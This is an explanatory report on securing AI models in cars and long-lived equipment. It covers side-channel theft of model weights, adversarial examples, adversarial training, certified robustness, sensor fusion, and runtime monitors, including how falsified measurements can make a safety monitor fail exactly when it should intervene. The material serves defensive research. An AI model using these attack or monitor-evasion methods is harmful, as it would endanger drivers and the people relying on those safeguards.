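A carmaker can often fix faulty software with an update, but it can't fix the first program in a secure-boot chain this way. The manufacturer builds that program permanently into the chip so that an attacker can't replace it with a version that accepts anything. An update also can't change how the circuits react to a disturbance. The full remedy is a new chip, which protects only cars built afterward unless the maker also replaces the computers in older ones. Half of the cars built in 2019 could still be on the road in 2034.

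This also limits what a maker gains by replacing a leaked model. If the new weights go to the same computers, an attacker who could break into one before can try to copy the new weights too.

Giving each device its own key limits some of the damage. A key extracted from one car then opens only that car's encrypted files, rather than every car's, and the maker can stop serving a computer whose identity key has leaked. However, the maker has to create, register and deliver a key for every unit. Per-device keys can protect an owner's videos or stop one car from posing as another, but they do much less to keep a shared model secret, because every car's file decrypts to the same weights and a single successful attack exposes the fleet's model.

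### Running the model in a protected area

A trusted execution environment is an area of a processor whose memory the device's other software cannot read, even if an attacker controls the operating system. Tesla's protected memory for weights works on a similar principle. As long as the model stays inside the protected area, an attacker who reads the ordinary memory won't find its weights.

These environments have two main drawbacks, which Nayan and colleagues explain: they usually have too little memory for a large model, and they run it slowly. Several designs also can't use the graphics processor, which normally does most of the computation. Slow processing is a serious problem in a vehicle, where a camera that takes 30 pictures a second leaves about 33 milliseconds to process each one.

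Some designs save space by keeping only the sensitive layers of the network inside the protected area and running the others outside it. The intermediate results that pass between the two areas can reveal something about the model, so the device has to disguise them too. Nayan and colleagues tested one such design, ShadowNet. They reproduced its published results on three standard networks, but only after a lot of manual preparation, and they could not test it on the models they had collected from real apps.

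Tsiatsikas and colleagues write that isolating a model makes attacks harder, but that numerous studies have found ways to bypass the isolation. A maker who uses a trusted execution environment therefore still needs to plan for someone publishing a way to bypass it.

### Measuring power use and radio emissions

Even if the file stays encrypted and the boot protection holds, information about the weights can leak while the chip runs, because it computes with the decrypted weights. The leak happens through a side channel, an unintended physical trace of a computation that reveals something about it. A chip's power use and radio emissions vary slightly with the numbers it is processing, and with enough measurements, an attacker can use statistics to connect the variation to particular numbers. Researchers have used side channels since the 1990s to recover secret keys from smart cards.

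Side channels can also reveal a model's design. *Securing Deep Learning Hardware* (Mohammadi, Hashemi and Mohammadi, 2026) describes a study in which researchers observed only how a chip used its memory, while the data stayed encrypted. They narrowed the design of AlexNet, a 2012 image-recognition model, to 24 possibilities. Most attempts to recover weights assume the design is known, which is often realistic because many products use published designs.

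*BarraCUDA* (Horvath, Chmielewski and colleagues, 2023) was the first work to recover weights from a graphics processor through a physical side channel. The researchers studied two Nvidia Jetson computers, small boards used in robots, drones and smart cameras. They assumed an attacker who has full physical access, knows the network's design and owns an identical device to practice on. They recovered 9,564 parameters from the first two layers of an image-recognition network that has millions in total.

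The measurements took 10 days. Mohammadi and colleagues put the number of measurements at around 15 million, and Horvath and colleagues give an upper limit of 20 million. The analysis then took about six minutes per weight, so one machine would need 40 days for 9,564 weights and 57 years for a model with five million. Many machines can share the work, though, and Horvath and colleagues judged that a full model was beyond their own computing resources but not beyond those of a well-funded company or state.

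On the newer of the two boards, which stored each weight as an 8-bit integer, the team needed one day of measuring but recovered only 316 weights, all from the first layer. In later layers, this chip combines four weights in a single step, so an attacker has to tell apart about 4.3 billion combinations instead of 256 values.

Nvidia acknowledged the findings and recommended that users follow its guidelines for preventing physical access. A carmaker can hardly prevent such access, because it sells the device to the person who might attack it.

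### Why a complete copy is so hard to measure

Qaiss and colleagues, who include three of BarraCUDA's five authors, reported in November 2026 that recovering a complete model is much harder than those first results might suggest. The BarraCUDA network had random, untrained weights. Its analysis also used the correct values of earlier weights to recover each new one, while a real attacker would have to use their own guesses, some of them wrong.

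Qaiss and colleagues simulated the attack with about 12 million measurements and noise set to match the BarraCUDA results. Under the original favorable conditions, they recovered 86% of the first layer's weights exactly. With a trained network and no correct values to help, they recovered 34% in the first layer and less than 2% in the second.

They also simulated an ideal attacker, whose measurements contain no noise. The number of measurements needed for a working copy grew exponentially with the network's depth. An eight-layer network took 5,000 measurements and an 11-layer one took 20,000. For a 21-layer network, 200,000 were not enough, and the attempt cost more than $5,000 in computing. The number of weights seemed to matter little, since the 21-layer network had about 11 million and the 11-layer one had 9.7 million. Recovering the secret key of AES, a standard cipher, took fewer than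 ten measurements under the same conditions.

Part of the explanation is that a classifier discards detail as it works. Many different pictures of a stop sign produce similar numbers in the last layers, but the statistics depend on variation. Rounding can also make a slightly wrong weight produce the same sums as the right one, so that measuring those sums cannot distinguish the two. For example, a 16-bit number between 8 and 16 can change only in steps of about 0.008, so adding either 0.001 or 0.002 to 8 still gives 8.

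Even 150,000 noise-free measurements did not recover every weight of the eight-layer network exactly. Adding a little noise raised the number of measurements needed for a working copy from 5,000 to about 200,000. With realistic noise, the first layer alone took more than ten million. Qaiss and colleagues conclude that recovering the exact weights of a full model under realistic conditions remains an open problem.

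An approximate copy is much easier to make than an exact one. The copy made from 5,000 noise-free measurements classified pictures about as accurately as the original, although some of its weights were wrong. The rounding that hides the exact weights also makes small errors in the copy's weights less harmful, because many of them disappear from later sums. The researchers also tested incomplete copies, keeping the layers they had recovered and training the rest themselves. Adversarial examples made with these copies fooled the original more often than examples from a surrogate trained from scratch.

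None of this guarantees that a car's model is safe from measurement for its whole service life. Qaiss and colleagues tested only 16-bit floating-point numbers, and they say models using integers may be easier to recover. Models in small devices often use integers. Measuring methods may also improve over 15 years, while the chip in the car stays the same.

### Hiding the traces

Protections against side channels cost speed, power, space or money. These are the main ones in the survey by Mohammadi and colleagues:

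| Protection | What it does | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Masking | Combines secret values with random numbers during the computation and removes the random part afterward | Slower results, moderately more power |
| Shuffling | Changes the order of the operations each time | Slower results, more power |
| Added noise | Covers the signal with random activity | More power |
| Balanced logic | Makes the chip draw the same power whatever the data | Larger chip, slower results |
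| Shielding and filtering | Blocks or smooths the emissions | Extra space and expense, very little delay |

Horvath and colleagues expect shuffling to make recovery significantly harder. They also suggest masking, but warn that it may slow a real-time system unacceptably. The smallest chips lack the resources for masking, according to the survey that Tsiatsikas and colleagues cite. Noise forces an attacker to take more measurements but doesn't make the attack impossible, so it is weaker against an attacker who has years to take them. Shielding is common in military equipment, where captured weapons have led to anti-tamper rules, but it probably protects better against someone picking up signals from nearby than against someone who can open the case.

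Most makers probably have more urgent weaknesses to fix than side channels. An attacker who can get a decryption key through a weakness in the boot protection has no reason to spend ten days on measurements and months on analysis. Nayan and colleagues knew of no industry defenses against side-channel attacks, and leaving them out may be sensible if easier attacks still work.

### What a copy is worth to an attacker

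An attacker without the model can still use a surrogate, so the value of a copy depends on how much better it works. Zhou, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *Investigating White-Box Attacks for On-Device Models*, studied this with 244 models from apps on Google Play. The files contained the weights and the design, but in a compiled format that runs a model without being able to compute gradients. A gradient shows, for each pixel, whether making it slightly brighter or darker would push the model toward an error. In the notation for adversarial examples, it is

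∇<sub>*x*</sub> *L*(θ, *x*, *y*),

where *L* measures how far the output of a model with weights θ is from the correct label *y* for the picture *x*. Without gradients, an attacker has to estimate them from many queries or take them from a surrogate.

The compiled format made the models harder to attack, but only until someone wrote a better converter. Existing software could convert only 16 of the 244 models to a format that supplies gradients. Zhou and colleagues wrote a program that converted 92.6% of them. Using the converted models instead of surrogates raised the attack success rate from 10.23% to 89.03%, with alterations that were a hundred times smaller and therefore harder for people to notice.

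The low success rate with surrogates agrees with the transfer tests by Song and colleagues and the car tests by Wang and colleagues. The experiments differ too much to compare directly, but in all of them an attacker without the model failed most of the time.

The 89% figure is harder to apply to cars because it comes from models in phone apps. An attacker who feeds a picture directly to a model controls every pixel, but a car's camera captures a printed sign at varying distances and in varying light. The car's memory for signs can also defeat an attack meant to hide one, even when the attacker has white-box access. A stolen copy therefore doesn't guarantee success on the road, though it helps the attacker pick the most promising signs to try.

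Research on protecting models inside devices has focused mainly on keeping them secret. In the review by Tsiatsikas and colleagues, about half of the defense papers address model theft. Roughly a third of the attack papers address adversarial attacks, but the review lists no defense papers on them. A manufacturer that follows this literature may protect its model well against theft but leave it easy to fool once someone extracts a copy from a single unit.

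## How much robustness can be built in before the model is frozen?

Training can make a model much harder to fool, even for an attacker who has its weights, but the protection is partial. On the most widely used test, which makes barely visible changes to tiny photographs, the most robust published model still gets about one in four wrong. Such models make more mistakes when the attacker uses other kinds of changes, such as stickers or rotations. Mathematical guarantees of robustness are also possible, but they cover only small changes and take a lot of computing. Equipment makers therefore also need protections outside the model, such as a second sensor or a limit on what the model can make the machine do.

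### Assuming that the weights will leak

Kerckhoffs's principle, applied to an AI model, means that a maker should judge robustness as if attackers already had the weights, the design and a description of every defense. The case for this grows stronger the longer the equipment stays in service, because a model installed across a large fleet will almost certainly leak eventually.

Keeping the model secret is still worthwhile, since attackers fail much more often without it. But secrecy only helps until the model leaks. After that, any robustness has to come from the weights as the maker froze them, or from the rest of the machine.

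*RobustBench*, a public ranking of robust image classifiers, scores each model with AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks, some of which use the model's weights. Its organizers also invite outsiders to try attacks designed for individual models.

*Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks* (2020), the paper that introduced AutoAttack, retested published defenses and found that some were much weaker than reported. One fell from 32% accuracy under attack to 0.3%, and another from 67% to 27%. A carmaker that had built one of these defenses into a car in 2019 would have learned of the weakness a year later. However, a 2018 model by Madry and colleagues, which used a method called adversarial training, lost only three points, from 47% to 44%.

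### Adversarial training

In adversarial training, developers attack the model throughout its training and teach it the correct answers. *Auto-ART* (2026), a paper on automated robustness testing, credits Madry and colleagues with the standard mathematical form:

min<sub>θ</sub> E<sub>(*x*,*y*)</sub> [ max<sub>‖δ‖<sub>∞</sub> ≤ ε</sub> *L*(θ, *x* + δ, *y*) ]

As before, *L* measures how far the model's output is from the correct label *y*, and δ is the alteration to the picture *x*. ‖δ‖<sub>∞</sub> is the largest change to any single color value, and ε is the limit on it. In the inner part (max), the attacker finds the allowed alteration that does the most harm to a model with weights θ. In the outer part (min), the developer chooses weights that keep the error low on average (E) on those altered pictures.

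In adversarial training, a program takes a small batch of training pictures and searches for a harmful alteration to each one. It then adjusts the weights so that the model labels the altered pictures more accurately, and moves on to the next batch. It has to search again every time because alterations that worked against the old weights may not work against the new ones. Adversarial training doesn't guarantee robustness, because the search is approximate and a better one might find an alteration that the program missed.

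Searching also takes up most of the computing in training. In *Adapting to Evolving Adversaries with Regularized Continual Robust Training*, Dai, Cianfarani and colleagues (2025) used ten search steps per picture. Each step takes about as much computing as an ordinary training step, so training takes roughly eleven times as much computing as it would without the search. The maker does this extra computing only once, and a hardened model runs no slower in the car than an ordinary model of the same size.

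Using too few search steps in training can ruin a model's robustness, and a maker who checks only ordinary accuracy won't notice. *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* (2025) reports that, at the usual attack limit, one method with a single search step produced models that labeled 85% of unaltered pictures correctly but 0% under attack. At half that limit, models trained with the same method labeled 62% correctly under attack.

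Adversarial training also works outside image recognition. *Robustness Evaluation and Detection of Transferable Adversarial Attacks in ML-Based NIDS* (2026) applied it to network intrusion detection models, which infrastructure operators might use. The attacks' average success rate fell from 56% to 25%, and the models' accuracy rose slightly. However, the models resisted some attacks much better than others.

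### How robust the best models are

Most research on robustness uses CIFAR-10, a collection of 32-by-32-pixel photographs of ten kinds of animals and vehicles. In the usual test, the attacker may change every color value by up to 8 on a scale from 0 to 255, which most people wouldn't notice. Robust accuracy is the share of test pictures that the model still labels correctly when an attacker may alter them within such a limit.

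*VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared 186 hardened models from RobustBench with the best ordinary models for the same pictures. CIFAR-100 has 100 kinds of object, compared with ten in CIFAR-10, and ImageNet has larger photographs of 1,000 kinds.

| Pictures and attack limit | Hardened models | Their ordinary accuracy | Their robust accuracy | Ordinary accuracy of the best ordinary model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
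| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | The most robust one | 93.6% | 75.3% | 99.5% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Average of 98 | 87.5% | 53.4% | 99.5% |
| CIFAR-100, 8/255 | Average of 38 | 66.6% | 32.1% | 96.1% |
| ImageNet, 4/255 | Average of 30 | 73.1% | 46.7% | 91.0% |

The most robust CIFAR-10 model comes from *MeanSparse* (2024), which took the previous record holder, already trained, and filtered out small variations in its internal signals. This raised robust accuracy from 73.7% to 75.3% with almost no loss of ordinary accuracy.

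Hardening itself has a larger drawback, because it makes models less accurate on unaltered pictures. The record model makes about 13 times as many mistakes on them as the best ordinary one (6.4% against 0.5%), though part of that gap comes from differences in design. When Bunzel compared hardened models with ordinary ones of the same or a closely related design, hardening lowered accuracy by an average of 7.6 points on CIFAR-10 and 8.5 on ImageNet. Every car reads ordinary signs every day, and very few will ever meet an attacker, so hardening a model could easily cause more misread signs than it prevents.

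A robust accuracy of 75% means that the model gets three quarters of the pictures right under attack and a quarter wrong. It does not mean that each attack has a one-in-four chance of success, because an attacker who can choose which sign to alter, or from which direction the car will see it, can look for a picture in the vulnerable quarter.

There may be room to make models more robust before they are frozen. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) cites research in which robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 rose with larger models and more training data, then leveled off near 90%. Some of the remaining errors were on images that the attack had altered so much that people misread them too. But a car's computer can only run a model of limited size.

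### What the attack limit leaves out

The usual limit allows tiny changes to the whole picture, but a sticker changes a small area a great deal. *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* (2026) tested hardened models against attackers who could change 20 of a picture's 1,024 pixels by any amount. One model hardened to the usual limit was right on only about 7% of the pictures under the strongest testing, compared with about 32% for a model trained against changes to a few pixels.

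The limit also leaves out slight rotations and shifts of the whole picture, and changes in color. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data* cites work in which changing only the hue and saturation cut networks' accuracy on CIFAR-10 to below 10%.

In another way, the benchmark is harder than real driving, because its attacker can edit the image file directly and someone who alters a real sign cannot. Robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 is useful for comparing defenses but would be a poor predictor of how often a car will misread an altered sign.

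### Guarantees from randomized smoothing

Certified robustness can rule out a better attack on an individual picture, which adversarial training cannot do. *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (2026) describes it as a proof that the model's prediction stays the same for every alteration within a stated set. The proof holds even if the attacker has the weights or someone invents a new attack later, which makes it very attractive for a model that has to last 15 years.

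For large networks, the leading method is randomized smoothing. The computer makes many copies of the picture and adds different random noise to each one. The model labels every copy, and the label with the most votes becomes the answer. If *f* is the original model, the smoothed model *g* is

*g*(*x*) = the label *c* with the highest Pr[*f*(*x* + η) = *c*],

where η is noise from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. The guarantee comes from the size of the majority. Let *p* be a lower bound on the probability that a noisy copy gets the winning label, which the computer estimates from the votes with, say, 99.9% confidence. Then no alteration shorter than

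*R* = σΦ<sup>−1</sup>(*p*)

can change the winning label. Here Φ<sup>−1</sup> is the inverse of the normal distribution function and turns a probability into a number of standard deviations. To measure the length of an alteration, one squares the change to each color value, on a scale from 0 to 1, adds up the squares and takes the square root.

If σ = 0.5 and *p* = 0.9, then Φ<sup>−1</sup>(0.9) is about 1.28 and *R* is 0.5 × 1.28, or about 0.64. A small alteration shifts the cloud of noisy copies only a little, so most of the new cloud overlaps the old one. After an alteration of length *r*, the winning label still has a probability of at least Φ(Φ<sup>−1</sup>(*p*) − *r*/σ), which stays above one half until *r* reaches *R*.

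A radius of 0.64 is small. Spread evenly over a CIFAR-10 picture, it allows a change of about 3 out of 255 in each color value. Turning a single pixel from black to white is a change of length 1.73, well outside the radius. Even if 100,000 noisy copies all got the same label, *R* would be only about 1.9, so the guarantee would still not cover a sticker. More noise gives a larger radius but makes the picture harder to recognize.

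The proof also doesn't establish that the label is right, only that it won't change. It covers alterations that add something to the color values, so even a slight rotation can fall outside it. The title of one position paper, *Certified Robustness Does Not (Yet) Imply Model Security* (2025), is a fair warning to anyone who might use the word "certified" to sell a product.

*Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (Lin, Mazumder and colleagues, 2026) reports results for standard smoothing on CIFAR-10 with σ = 0.5. After training on noisy pictures, the model labeled 63.4% of pictures correctly. It gave a correct label with a guaranteed radius of at least 0.5 for 41.4% of pictures, and of at least 1 for 21.8%. Without noisy training, it labeled only 8.4% correctly, so a maker can't simply add smoothing to a finished model and expect it to work.

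Computing time is the other obstacle. A tight guarantee typically requires running the model on 10,000 to 100,000 noisy copies of each picture. With 100,000 copies, Lin and colleagues needed 91.8 seconds for one CIFAR-10 picture on a Jetson Orin Nano, a small Nvidia board. On a Raspberry Pi 4, a cheap hobby computer, a smaller network took 690.9 seconds.

Their own method took 2.8 seconds on the Jetson and 1.4 on the Raspberry Pi. It runs the model once and estimates mathematically how noise would affect the output. They present the result as a formal guarantee, but the bound on *p* now comes from an approximation of the model, so the guarantee is only as accurate as that approximation. Makers of small devices often take another shortcut, shrinking the model by removing some weights or storing them less precisely. *Rethinking Randomized Smoothing from the Perspective of Scalability* (2023)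 points out that this produces a different model, to which the original guarantee may not apply.

Using fewer copies may be more practical. If 100 noisy copies all get the same label, then *p* is at least 0.93 with 99.9% confidence, and with σ = 0.5 the radius is 0.75. At the speed Lin and colleagues measured, 100 copies would take the Jetson about a tenth of a second. That is three times too slow for a camera taking 30 pictures a second, and road images are much larger than 32 by 32 pixels. Faster chips could close that gap, but they would not make the radius large enough to cover the change a sticker makes.

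### Attacks that appear after delivery

Makers can train a model only against attacks they know of or can imagine. Dai and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 model against small changes in color values, and it labeled 69.7% of pictures correctly under that attack. Under a spatial attack, which slightly moves parts of the picture instead of recoloring them, it labeled only 2.08% correctly. The spatial attack was published in 2018, so it only stands in for a future attack here, but a model frozen before then could have failed in the same way.

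The results are worse when the attacker can choose among many methods. Dai and colleagues tested a similar model against 12 kinds of attack. The model scored 0.1% when a picture counted only if it was classified correctly under all 12. Variants trained to cope better with unfamiliar attacks reached at most 8.4%, less than the 10% that random guessing would score on ten kinds of object.

Deepfake detectors, which try to recognize fake images of people, have the same weakness. *Deepfake detectors are DUMB* (2026) trained five detectors against one attack at a time. In two of these experiments, the attack used in training succeeded at most 1.4% of the time after training, but two other attacks succeeded between 7% and 72% of the time.

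Hardening can also help attackers indirectly. *Defense That Attacks* (2025) found that adversarial examples made on hardened models transfer to other hardened models better than examples made on ordinary models do.

A maker can improve the odds before delivery. Dai and colleagues proved that the gap between a model's errors under two attacks is limited by how far each attack can move the model's raw scores, the numbers from which it picks a label. They therefore added a penalty to the training objective:

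training error + λ × (average of max ‖*h*(*x′*) − *h*(*x*)‖<sub>2</sub>),

where *h*(*x*) stands for the raw scores for a picture, *x′* is an altered version of it, and λ sets the weight of the penalty. With the penalty, robust accuracy under the spatial attack rose from 2.08% to 48.23%, although the model had never seen that attack in training. Ordinary accuracy fell by less than two points, and training took about twice as long. For equipment that can't get updates, this may be the most useful result in the paper, though it comes from tiny pictures and known attacks.

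For equipment that can get updates, the paper studies continual robust training, in which the maker keeps training the delivered model as new attacks appear. The aim is a model that resists all known attacks well, has some resistance to a new one, and recovers fully within a set grace period. Fine-tuning took 1.6 to 8.5 hours per new attack, compared with 13 to 61 hours for retraining from scratch against all four attacks. Fine-tuning can weaken the model against older attacks, but the same penalty reduced this effect.

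Retraining from scratch still gave better results on the other two picture collections, and Dai and colleagues say it remains unclear which approach is best. The CIFAR-10 model, which was first trained against one attack and then fine-tuned three times, all with the penalty, resisted all four attacks on 35% of the pictures. So even a maker that updates promptly would ship a model that an informed attacker can usually fool.

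### Adding a second sensor

Since the model alone can't be made safe, makers can add protections around it, such as a second sensor that works differently from the camera, so that one trick doesn't fool both. Radar, for example, isn't affected by paint or stickers and can measure distance in the dark.

How much extra sensors improve robustness depends on how the software combines their data. Zhou, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested five published systems on recorded driving data in *Adversarial Robustness of Camera-Radar Sensor Fusion for Autonomous Driving*. When they blurred the camera picture heavily, the detection scores of the two systems that find objects fell by about a quarter, even though the radar data were intact. In one of the three systems that estimate distance, the average error grew fivefold. When they deleted 70% of the radar points and left the camera picture unchanged, the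 detection scores fell by less than 3%.

The camera could evidently make up for a damaged radar, but not the other way around. Zhou and colleagues explain that these systems depend mainly on the camera. The software commonly finds possible objects in the picture first, then keeps only the radar readings that match one. This makes false radar echoes fairly harmless, but if the camera misses a truck, the software may throw away the truck's radar readings too. The experiments used blur and lens distortion, affecting one sensor at a time, so they don't show what a carefully designed attack could do.

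Some attacks have fooled two sensors together. Gupta and Passerone describe an attack on systems that combine a camera with lidar, a laser scanner that measures distances. Its designers kept the false lidar data consistent with the camera picture, so a check for disagreement between the two would find little. The designers tested it on five models that combined the sensors in three ways. Another attack used a patch to hide pedestrians from both ordinary and infrared detectors. Adding a second sensor makes an attack harder to develop, but someone who owns the car can work on one for years.

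Radar doesn't help with road signs, so the obvious second source is a map. A plausibility check could compare the camera's reading with the mapped limit, or reject a sudden jump from 35 to 85 mph like the one in the Tesla tests. But maps miss temporary limits at roadworks, and always following either source would make the other largely redundant. A sensible rule might be to accept a lower limit from either source and a higher one only when both agree. An attacker could then slow the car down but not speed it up. Such rules can still have side effects, like the sign memory that Wang and colleagues found, which helps against hidden signs but not against fake ones.

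### Monitors, limits and fallback

A maker can also limit what happens after the model is fooled. In the Simplex architecture, which engineers developed for aircraft and other control systems, a capable but unproven controller, such as an AI model, runs the machine most of the time. A monitor switches to a simpler, trusted controller when the machine is about to leave the range of conditions from which that controller could still recover. The monitor can do this without identifying why the AI model went wrong, and an attacker who steals the model's weights gains no control over the simpler controller.

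*The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025) adapts this design to vehicles that use deep learning. It runs the AI software and the safety software on one computer, separated by a hypervisor, a program that divides a computer into isolated parts. Its developers still want to measure how much delay the isolation adds, which matters because a late switch may be useless. *GUARDIAN* (2026) proposes a safety filter that corrects the command instead of switching controllers. It combines a mathematical analysis of the vision model with a calculation of which situations the machine can still handle safely.

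All these designs are vulnerable because the monitor needs to know what the machine is doing. *Runtime Assurance Under Measurement Attack* (2026), a study of learned control in mobile networks, argues that every published guarantee found in its search assumes the monitor's errors are either zero or random. Random errors make the monitor fail at a predictable rate, but an attacker who can falsify its measurements can make it fail exactly when it should step in. A monitor that shares the model's camera is therefore a weak safeguard against an altered sign, and one that relies on wheel speed and radar is probably better.

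False alarms are a problem too. *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025) evaluates monitors by how much safety they add and how much they reduce the system's availability. If a car brakes whenever its monitor reports uncertainty, drivers will switch the feature off, and an attacker can stop traffic by triggering those reports. An aircraft can't stop in flight, so its fallback must be able to keep flying it.

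*Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), by the US cybersecurity agency CISA and eight other agencies, recommends limiting AI's active control of industrial equipment unless a human is involved. It also advises operators to set safe operating bounds, decide in advance when poor performance will trigger a return to non-AI systems, and make sure they can go back to conventional automation or manual control.

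These measures don't depend on the weights, so they remain in place if the weights leak, and they can protect against attacks that nobody has invented yet. But manual control requires people who can run the equipment safely by hand. CISA warns that operators who rely too much on AI may lose that skill, and once the equipment has been in service for 15 years, the people who used to run the plant manually may have retired.

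## Can a leaked model be replaced by one that resists the same attacks?

An owner can replace a leaked model several times if they know about the leak and the attacker can't get the replacement. In tests from 2022, a system called Neo replaced a leaked image classifier seven to ten times before attacks built on the stolen versions succeeded more than 20% of the time. But Neo was designed for a company server, whereas a carmaker sends each new version to every car, including the attacker's, and may never learn that someone has copied it. Giving each car its own models avoids part of this problem, but related designs did poorly in a later test. All these studies date from 2019 to 2024, so their numbers apply to the models and attacks of those years.

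### Why retraining alone may not help

Adversarial examples made for a leaked model often also work against a newly trained replacement. The replacement has different weights, but it learns the same task, usually from the same pictures, so it tends to have similar weaknesses.

Some attacks transfer more often than others. Song and colleagues measured transfer rates of 7% to 17% using the smallest alterations they could find that made the original model give the wrong label. Larger alterations transferred more often. *Post-breach Recovery* (Shan, Ding and colleagues, 2022) used attacks that usually made the leaked model almost certain of the wrong label. These succeeded 97.2% of the time on leaked versions and 86.6% on the next version, even though the researchers had deliberately trained that version to be different.

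Some simple ways of varying the training don't produce a replacement that resists the same attacks. Ding, Bhagoji and colleagues explain in *Towards Scalable and Robust Model Versioning* (2024) that models trained from different random starting weights, or on the same pictures in a different order, tend to converge on similar solutions. Using a different network design may reduce how often attacks transfer to the new model, but it isn't guaranteed to, and an owner has only a few good designs to choose from.

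New training data can help, but may be hard to get. Shan and colleagues mention a collection of about 10,000 skin lesion pictures that took 20 years to assemble. A carmaker can photograph road signs much more easily, but the new photographs will show the same signs. Adversarial examples can transfer even between models trained on different data.

### How Neo detects attacks on older versions

Shan and colleagues accepted that some attacks would transfer, so they designed Neo to combine each new version with a filter that catches them.

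To make a version, the owner adds unrelated pictures, called hidden data, to the training data under the existing labels and trains a model from scratch. One version of an animal classifier might learn to label stop signs as "frog", while another learns to label yield signs that way. An image generator supplies the hidden data, so the owner can make many versions. Accuracy on ordinary pictures hardly changes because real frogs look nothing like road signs. It fell by less than one percentage point on all four tasks in the tests. But the hidden data change how the model responds to unusual inputs, including adversarial examples.

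The filter uses the fact that an attacker can only fit an adversarial example to the versions they have stolen. The new version may still give the wrong label, but usually with less confidence. For each picture *x*, the filter computes

Δ(*x*) = max<sub>*j*</sub> [*L*(θ<sub>new</sub>, *x*, *ŷ*) − *L*(θ<sub>*j*</sub>, *x*, *ŷ*)],

where *ŷ* is the label that the new version gives to *x*, and θ<sub>*j*</sub> stands for the weights of the *j*-th leaked version. The loss *L* is the negative logarithm of the probability that a model assigns to *ŷ*, so Δ compares the two models' confidence in the same label. After a single leak, attacks on a CIFAR-10 model typically had a Δ of 1.62, which means that the leaked version was about five times as confident as the new one. On ordinary pictures, both versions are about equally confident and Δ is close to zero.

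The owner sets the filter's alarm threshold by running ordinary pictures through it and deciding how many false alarms are acceptable. Most of the tests allowed a false alarm rate of 5%. The filter doesn't need to catch attacks that fail to transfer, since they don't produce the label the attacker wanted.

Shan and colleagues also give a mathematical explanation for a simplified case. They treat both models as linear near the altered picture, with the same slope but outputs that differ by a constant *D*, and measure loss as squared error. If the attacker has reduced the loss on the leaked model to at most γ, its output is within √γ of the attacker's target. In the worst case for the defender, the difference *D* moves the new model's output toward that target. Even then, the new model's loss exceeds the old one's by at least

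(*D* − √γ)<sup>2</sup> − γ = *D*(*D* − 2√γ).

This is positive when *D* is more than twice √γ. It grows as γ shrinks, so an attacker who fits the leaked model more precisely is easier to detect. Real networks aren't linear, so the calculation doesn't prove that Neo works, but the experiments showed the same pattern.

### Seven to ten recoveries

Shan and colleagues measured success by the number of breaches recoverable, which is how many times a model can leak before attacks built on the stolen versions succeed against its replacement more than 20% of the time. They chose 20% partly because an attacker would then need about five attempts on average. That limit is lenient for a car, because the owner of a similar car can test five altered signs in private.

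The researchers trained 100 versions for each of four tasks. Their attackers had every leaked version and 10% of the original training data, and designed each adversarial example against all the leaked versions together. For comparison, the team adapted four other defenses to the same purpose. TRS trains a group of models together so that their gradients differ. A method by Abdelnabi and Fritz trains each model in a group to resist attacks made for the others, and the team also tested its own variant with varied network designs. Trapdoor, an earlier defense by several of Neo's designers, plants weaknesses in a single model so that attacks on it become recognizable. The ranges in the table cover three standard attacks.

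| Task | Neo: breaches recoverable | TRS | Three other methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ten kinds of object | 7.1–9.1 | 0.4–0.7 | 1.1–1.7 |
| Skin lesions, seven kinds | 7.5–9.8 | 0.5–0.9 | 0.9–1.7 |
| Faces of 1,283 people | 7.9–10.9 | 0.5–0.7 | 1.1–1.8 |
| ImageNet, 1,000 kinds of object | 7.5–9.7 | 0.1–0.4 | 0.2–1.4 |

Shan and colleagues write in their introduction that existing ensemble methods recover from fewer than one breach, but in their results only TRS stays below one on every task. Neo's advantage over these methods is still very large.

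After one leak, Neo's filter caught at least 99.3% of the attacks. The filter gets weaker as more versions leak, because an adversarial example that works on several versions fits each of them less closely. With seven leaked CIFAR-10 versions, the typical Δ fell from 1.62 to 0.60, and the filter caught 81% of attacks.

False alarms would be a bigger problem in a car than on a server. At a rate of 5%, a camera taking 30 pictures a second would set off about 90 alarms a minute if the filter checked every picture. The car could wait for several alarms in a row before reacting, but nobody has measured how waiting would affect the number of recoveries. With no false alarms, Neo could still recover from about four breaches.

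The filter also needs more computing time after every leak, because it runs all the leaked versions as well as the new one. On a powerful desktop graphics card, processing one ImageNet picture took 13 milliseconds before any leak and 91 after seven, nearly three times as long as a car's camera allows. A company can add graphics cards to its server, but a car usually keeps the computer it was built with.

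Shan and colleagues then tested seven attacks designed against Neo. These attackers knew the method and had the image generator, but not the hidden data for each version. Four attacks tried to fit the stolen versions less closely, and lowered the number of recoveries by at most about one. In one case, the examples that transferred got past the filter 37% of the time, but fewer than 36% transferred. The other three attacks modified the stolen versions first and lowered the number of recoveries by up to 1.7, with a worst result of 5.4 on CIFAR-10.

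Neo's designers ran all of these tests themselves, and they think someone could probably design a stronger attack. Many earlier defenses failed when other researchers retested them, so 5.4 is better read as an early estimate than a guaranteed minimum.

### Making the versions less alike

Two years later, Ding and colleagues, a team that included several of Neo's designers, reported a weakness in Neo's random choice of hidden data. They found that as more versions leaked, attacks continued to transfer at rates of around 90%, so almost all the protection had to come from the filter, which was becoming less effective. They therefore tried to choose hidden data that would reduce the transfer rate.

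Before a network assigns a label, it converts the picture into a list of numbers called features. For each label they want to protect, Ding and colleagues choose one point in this feature space, away from the features of real pictures. They make pictures whose features lie close to that point and train the new version to give those pictures the protected label. This changes the model's decision boundary in one direction. Pictures with scattered features would change it less, because their effects would partly cancel out.

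In the tests, the researchers trained 50 candidate versions this way and attacked each one using all the versions leaked so far. The candidate that best resisted the attacks became the next version.

Their theory uses a much simpler model, a linear support vector machine, which separates two classes of points on a plane with a straight line. Let *A*<sub>*i*</sub> be the region that version *i* wrongly assigns to the class the attacker wants. Every possible attack on that version lies in this region, so the transfer from version 1 to version 2 is

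area(*A*<sub>1</sub> ∩ *A*<sub>2</sub>) / area(*A*<sub>1</sub>).

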